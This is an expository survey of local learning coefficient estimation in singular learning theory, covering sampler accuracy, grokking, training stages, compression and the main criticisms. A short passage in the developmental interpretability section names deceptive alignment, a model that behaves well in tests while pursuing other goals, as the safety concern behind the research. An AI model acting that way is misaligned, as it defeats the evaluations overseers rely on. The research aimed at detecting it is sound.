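The best test of the estimator uses deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but many combinations of matrices have the same product, so the loss is highly degenerate. Aoyagi has derived an exact formula for their learning coefficient at any depth and width.

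When all L matrices are H by H, H is a multiple of L, and the true output is zero, the formula reduces to λ = H²(L + 1)/(4L). The table shows λ for H = 100.

| Matrices (L) | Parameters | Effective parameters (2λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 5,500 |

Lau and colleagues randomly generated networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters, and reported 545 runs. They chose one set of sampler settings for each class. The estimates closely followed Aoyagi's values across the whole range, both at the true weights and at weights found by training, even though the second case uses the same data twice. Some runs failed because the sampler diverged.

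This comparison was flawed because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all the optimal settings, whereas the estimates were for randomly chosen ones, whose true LLCs could be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, avoided this problem by constructing solutions whose exact LLC they could calculate. They compared five samplers at the most degenerate solutions, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters, and at more typical solutions, in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

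Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where that method's average error was near zero. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. Two variants with adaptive step sizes, based on the optimizers RMSProp and Adam, worked over a wider range of settings and ranked networks correctly more often, though they overestimated the LLC at typical solutions. Since most applications compare estimates, correct ranking probably matters more than absolute accuracy.

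### Where the estimates fail

The LLC estimate depends on the step size, chain length and γ, although the true LLC does not. If the steps are too small or the chain is too short, the loss is still rising when sampling ends and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, numerical error makes the estimate too high or infinite. A large γ outweighs the loss and makes the estimate insensitive to the local geometry.

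The choice of β also affects the estimate. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a larger nβ keeps sampling local and reduces bias, but it also slows the samples' movement and makes the estimate noisier. Researchers don't always set β as the theory prescribes. For a small language model, Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log 100, although training had used about five billion tokens. Estimates from studies with different settings are therefore hard to compare.

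It isn't clear what keeps the samples near the solution. In the runs with 100 million parameters, γ was 1, which would let a weight with no effect on the loss vary with a standard deviation of 1. But 50,000 steps at the step size used would move such a weight only about 0.03 from its starting point, so the samples stayed close mostly because the chain was too short to take them further. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the region that a chain effectively covers as a central open question. They also show that the usual convergence proofs for SGLD cannot apply to deep linear networks, because the gradient grows too quickly far from the optimum.

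Negative estimates are a more visible failure. They occur when the samples have a lower loss than the starting point, which is likely if training has not reached a minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, solves the case of a linear loss with gradient g, where the estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. With n = 1,000,000, γ = 100 and a gradient of length 0.001, the estimate is −52, which corresponds to an impossible −104 effective parameters. A positive estimate partway through training can contain the same error, hidden by a larger contribution from curvature.

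Another estimate uses the variance of the loss instead of its average rise. Under the volume law, (nβ)² times this variance also approaches λ, and there is no need to subtract a starting loss. But on the straight slope it gives +52, which looks valid but is just as wrong. Minibatch noise also inflates the estimate. In small networks that Cai trained to recognize handwritten digits, this noise accounted for 77.5% of the raw variance at one stage of training. Removing it revealed a dip and recovery that weren't visible in the raw figures.

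For transformers, there is no exact value to check any of these methods against. Hitchcock and Hoogland could only test whether estimates were stable, and a stable estimate can still be wrong. They tested estimates for the attention heads of a four-layer transformer (the parts that move information between positions in the text). The RMSProp variant gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp variant failed outright, while SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate numbers.

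Researchers in developmental interpretability mostly want to use the local learning coefficient (LLC) estimate to detect when a network's internal structure changes. A 2026 test used a toy network that compresses several sparse features (inputs that are usually zero) into two dimensions. In the standard example, the effective rank of its weight matrix, roughly the number of dimensions in use, jumps from about 1.81 to 2 late in training. Only about a quarter of 20 runs, differing only in random seed, had such a jump. In those runs, the LLC estimate was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points, but it did not indicate the earlier stage, around step 700, when the features first appeared. When the inputs were so dense that no jump could occur, the estimate drifted about three times as much over training as in the standard setting. The few runs with a jump in one toy model are weak evidence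 about large networks, but the drift is a good reason not to treat a change in the LLC estimate as evidence of new structure without a second measurement.

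## What the estimates show about neural networks, and the objections

Researchers in developmental interpretability study a network's internal structure by looking at how it changes during training. Much of this work comes from Timaeus, a research organization whose members include Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Daniel Murfet. They hold that two networks with the same parameter count and loss can differ in effective dimensionality, and that the difference reflects what each has learned. For example, a network that has memorized its training data should need more of its capacity than one that has found a general rule.

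### The argument for comparing networks by their LLC

Hoogland and van Wingerden want a way to tell networks apart. Comparing weights doesn't work, because very different weights can compute the same function and very similar weights can compute different ones. Comparing outputs thoroughly would take an astronomical number of inputs. They propose comparing LLCs instead, because the LLC is an invariant, a number that doesn't depend on how the network is parameterized. Two networks with different LLCs are qualitatively different, but the comparison is inconclusive if their LLCs are equal.

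Hoogland and van Wingerden are motivated by safety. They hope to distinguish a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well in tests while pursuing other goals, from an honest model that gives the same answers. They also want to detect sudden changes in a model's values or abilities during training. The first goal is the main one, but it remains untested because none of the experiments below involved a deceptive model.

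In theory, the LLC is linked to learning through the free energy, which near a solution w* is about nLₙ(w*) + λ(w*) log n. Bayesian learning favors the solution with the lower free energy, so if two solutions have equal loss, it favors the one with the lower LLC. If the losses differ, the favored solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.001 higher than solution B but an LLC that is 50 lower. Bayesian learning then favors A up to about 670,000 data points and B after that. Watanabe's theory describes such switches, called phase transitions, for Bayesian learning. Ordinary training instead takes many gradient steps on a fixed dataset, and the evidence that it behaves similarly is experimental.

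### Equal training loss, different estimates

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes. They varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum (how much of each step carries over into the next) one at a time. LLC estimates were lower and test accuracy was higher with higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not distinguish these networks. The estimates were also lower when large weights were penalized.

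Nobody knows the true LLC of a ResNet18, so only the ranking of the estimates is informative, and the sampler could have distorted even the ranking. A standard ResNet18 rescales the outputs of most layers to a fixed size. Larger weights in those layers therefore leave the function unchanged but make the loss less sensitive to a step of a given length, which could lower the estimate without changing the true LLC. The result for the weight penalty is some evidence against this explanation, since smaller weights should have raised the estimate.

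Grokking gives a similar comparison within a single training run. A network that groks fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly generalizes. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen and colleagues trained networks to add two numbers modulo 53, using 1,024 hidden units, a squaring activation, and 100 random seeds. While training accuracy stayed at its ceiling, the average LLC estimate, computed only from the training data, rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed.

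The trace of the Hessian, a simpler measure of total curvature, also peaked before the networks generalized and then fell. The two measures diverged only afterwards, when the trace began to rise while the LLC estimate kept falling until it reached a plateau. So in this experiment the LLC detected the transition no better than the trace did.

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ, but these do not explain the fall. For this network, the formulas give at most 27,136 for the memorizing solution and 80,896 for the generalizing solution. These values are not comparable, because the memorizing formula holds the hidden weights fixed and counts only output weights. The final LLC estimate grew linearly with the number of hidden units, although networks of every width generalized, which is a reason not to compare estimates across architectures.

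### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

It is tempting to conclude that a low λ means a simple function, and that this is why neural networks generalize. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, rejected this inference. Which functions a Bayesian learner favours depends on its prior and on how its parameters map to functions, and the theory makes few assumptions about either. One can therefore build a model in which low λ goes with complicated functions. Skalse's example has 15 parameters:

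f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the single data point (1, 1). Skalse argued that a high-degree solution such as x⁴ has a lower λ than simpler ones, because its parameters can vary in more directions without changing the function.

The example does not quite work. If the inputs take at least five different values, the excess loss behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. The coefficients share no parameters, so each adds ½ to λ, whether its true value is zero or not. λ is therefore 5/2 for every polynomial in the model. Only the multiplicity m differs, from 11 for the constant function to 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the simpler function.

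But the general point is right, as a small change to the model shows. Let the coefficient of x⁴ be 1 + v³, where v is the only parameter. If the coefficient's true value is 1, its excess loss is v⁶, which contributes 1/6 to λ. If its true value is 0, the loss is quadratic around v = −1 and the contribution is ½. This model therefore has a lower λ for functions that include x⁴ than for functions that don't.

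In the discussion below Skalse's essay, Murfet agreed that such models exist, but replied that λ measures how complex a distribution is to represent with the parameters of a particular model, not how complex it is in the abstract. On this view, Watanabe's theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data points can generalize at all, but not why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. It reduces that question to why their loss, λ and ν are low, which Murfet called important and unresolved.

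Skalse accepted this as an accurate statement of the criticism, and agreed that low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks. The correlation has some mathematical support. The two-weight tanh network has a lower λ when the true output is zero than when producing it requires the hidden unit, and redundant units generally leave more freedom in the weights. Networks therefore tend to have a lower λ for functions that a smaller network could compute. One still has to assume that natural data resemble such functions.

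Skalse prefers the explanation that randomly chosen network weights produce simple functions exponentially more often than complicated ones, and that training behaves roughly like a random choice among the weights that fit the data. This explanation doesn't require the limit of infinite data. Skalse considers that limit the wrong setting for studying why networks generalize, because classical learning theory already explains it there.

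### Stages of training

The search for phase transitions in real networks began with small transformers. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters on text and estimated its LLC at many points during training. They treated plateaus, where the estimate briefly stops rising or falling, as boundaries between stages.

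| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 |

In the third stage, the loss and the LLC estimate both fell. If the estimate is right, the network was predicting better with fewer effective parameters. The loss alone would not show the drop in effective parameters. Hoogland and colleagues also examined the network's behaviour and internal structure in each stage, which provides the second measurement needed alongside a change in the LLC estimate. The language results come from one training run, while a parallel experiment with small transformers that learned linear regression used five seeds.

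The absolute numbers are hard to believe. The estimate rose by 57.7 over the whole run, which corresponds to about 115 effective parameters in a network with 3 million parameters.

A later refinement applies the estimate to one part of a network at a time. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, used it to track individual attention heads in a two-layer transformer and found that the heads took on distinct roles over training. They also used it to find a previously unidentified circuit for multigrams, a type of token pattern.

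### Changing the coefficient on purpose

All of these results are correlations. A better test is to change the LLC of a solution and see whether networks learn a different one. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did this with transformers that classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. Their training data left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but was wrongly nested, so a network could fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. On the omitted strings, a network scores near 1 if it checks the nesting and near 0 if it counts.

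Wang and Murfet first measured how each solution's LLC would change if a given training example had slightly more weight. They call this change a susceptibility and estimate it from how the example's loss and the overall loss vary together across network weights sampled near the solution. Examples with very different susceptibilities for the two solutions were easy to describe. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end raised the LLC of the nesting solution. Strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, in which brackets often closed too early, seemed to raise the LLC of the counting solution.

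They then generated more strings of each kind, added them to the training data, and trained 100 new networks on each version.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

As intended, the "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of the nesting solution and left that of the counting solution nearly unchanged, and all 100 networks trained with them learned to count. The "almost equal" strings also shifted the networks in the predicted direction. They were meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and that of the nesting solution by much more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for their linear approximation.

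This is the best evidence that the LLC matters to what a network learns, since both predictions about the outcome were correct. However, the added strings could also have affected learning more directly. A string whose only fault is two extra brackets is a good example for teaching a network to count brackets, whatever its effect on the LLC. The experiment is also the closest to the safety concern behind this research, because the networks agreed on all the training data but behaved differently on other inputs. But the researchers knew both rules in advance and had examples of networks that followed each. Someone looking for a deceptive model would usually lack both that knowledge and those examples.

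In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet applied susceptibilities to the attention heads of the 3-million-parameter transformer. They targeted its induction circuit, a group of heads that continues phrases seen earlier in the text. Removing the most relevant tokens from the training loss almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, and giving them two or four times the usual weight made it form sooner.

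### Description length and compression

If effective dimensionality measures how much information a network's weights contain, a network with a low LLC should also compress well. *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, an October 2025 paper by Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, supports this idea with a theorem and tests it on language models.

The theorem is about two-part codes. The sender first transmits a distribution chosen from the model and then the data, encoded with that distribution. The redundancy Rₙ is the extra length compared with a code built from the true distribution. The theorem states that there is a two-part code with

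Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

These are the same terms that the free energy adds to the loss.

The proof constructs the code from a finite grid of distributions that sender and receiver agree on. Every distribution in the model is within a Kullback–Leibler divergence ε of some grid point. The codeword for a grid point has a length of minus the log of the share of parameter space within ε of it, so distributions that many parameter settings produce get short codewords. A finer grid shortens the data part and lengthens the codeword. The best ε is proportional to 1/n, because the fitted distribution is already about that far from the true one and more precision would be wasted. Setting ε = 1/n in the volume law then gives the formula, as it does for the free energy.

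The theorem assumes Watanabe's usual conditions, along with independent data, a realizable truth and a finite set of outcomes, each with a probability above some fixed positive bound under every parameter setting. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. Treating each full context window as a single data point partly avoids this problem.

The theorem gives the length of a message about data, while compressing a trained network means storing its weights in fewer bits. Urdshals and colleagues connect the two with an informal argument. Rounding each weight to a grid places the network somewhere in a small cell, and the cell should have no more volume than the set of weights whose loss is within ε of the original. This gives

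bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

They tested the relationship on Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of levels that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed more levels, and hence more bits. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, straight lines fitted the relationship with an R² of at least 0.98. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones gave a similar but looser pattern, which levelled off late in training for the largest model.

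The close fits support the theory less than they appear to. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the fitted lines are for the number of levels itself. The sizes do not match either, since the estimates were in the hundreds and an LLC of 500 would account for about 0.00000007 bits per weight in the largest model. The LLC and the number of levels also both rose steadily during training, so plotting the number of levels against the training step gives similar curves. A comparison of networks at the same stage of training, like the one with ResNet18, would be more convincing.

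The sampler settings probably explain why the estimates were so low. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300. For a quadratic loss, a direction needs a curvature of roughly γ/(nβ) to count toward the estimate. That threshold was 10 with their settings, compared with about 0.000014 in the largest experiments of Lau and colleagues. Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values for large networks among the problems with current practice, and they compare estimates only within one model, using the same settings throughout.

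### Does the singular limit apply to real networks?

The estimates are low and depend on the settings, which raises the question of what the sampler is measuring. Vaintrob's undated essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the estimates are valuable but don't confirm Watanabe's theory. The theory holds d fixed while n goes to infinity, and a network with very many parameters might need an amount of data exponential in some power of d before the limit is accurate. Vaintrob admits that this is a worst case and that such limits are often accurate with much less data.

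The theory also needs exact singularities, and almost any small change to a loss function removes them. Take the one-parameter excess loss w⁴, for which λ = ¼, and add 0.001w². The exact λ is now ½, as in a regular model. But the added term hardly matters for tolerances well above 0.000001, so with far fewer than a million data points the model still behaves as if λ were ¼. An estimate of ¼ would describe the model well at that scale but would be wrong in the limit of infinite data. For this reason Vaintrob prefers to describe the estimates as something like a heat capacity, which one can measure at a given temperature without assuming any singularity.

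One of Vaintrob's two examples in which the singular limit fails is a network that learns modular addition. A mean-field analysis predicts the free energy of such a network, and experiments agree with the prediction. The analysis treats the weights of each neuron as a random draw from one shared distribution. To a first approximation, every neuron contributes the same amount to the free energy. This amount comes from a numerical integral and, unlike λ, need not be rational.

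The other example is factoring a matrix into a product of two narrower ones, as in some methods for fine-tuning language models efficiently. The theory gives a useful answer if some of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent components) are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real weight matrices, the i-th singular value is often roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. For α = 0.4, the 1,000th value is 0.063 times the first, and the next is only 0.04% smaller, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat values as zero. According to Vaintrob, treating the small values as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. The essay doesn't include the calculation, so this example is harder to assess.

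Murfet addressed the same worry in the discussion with Skalse, saying that whether the limit is valid is an empirical question. The free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in toy models, but Murfet left open whether it would for language models. Urdshals and colleagues have since moved partly towards Vaintrob's position. They note that changing β changes how finely the sampler resolves the loss, and that the estimates are meaningful only up to this effect.

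In their 2026 grokking study, Cullen and colleagues derived a formula for the effective parameter count of a typical generalizing solution to modular addition. For the network with 1,024 hidden units, it gives 161,792, out of 162,816 weights. The rescaling symmetry accounts for the difference, which is one per hidden unit. Apart from this symmetry, the solution would be regular, much as Vaintrob expects of an exact loss. The true count could be lower if the trained network effectively uses fewer distinct units. The experiments confirmed only that the estimate grows linearly with width, which would also happen if every neuron contributed some other fixed amount.
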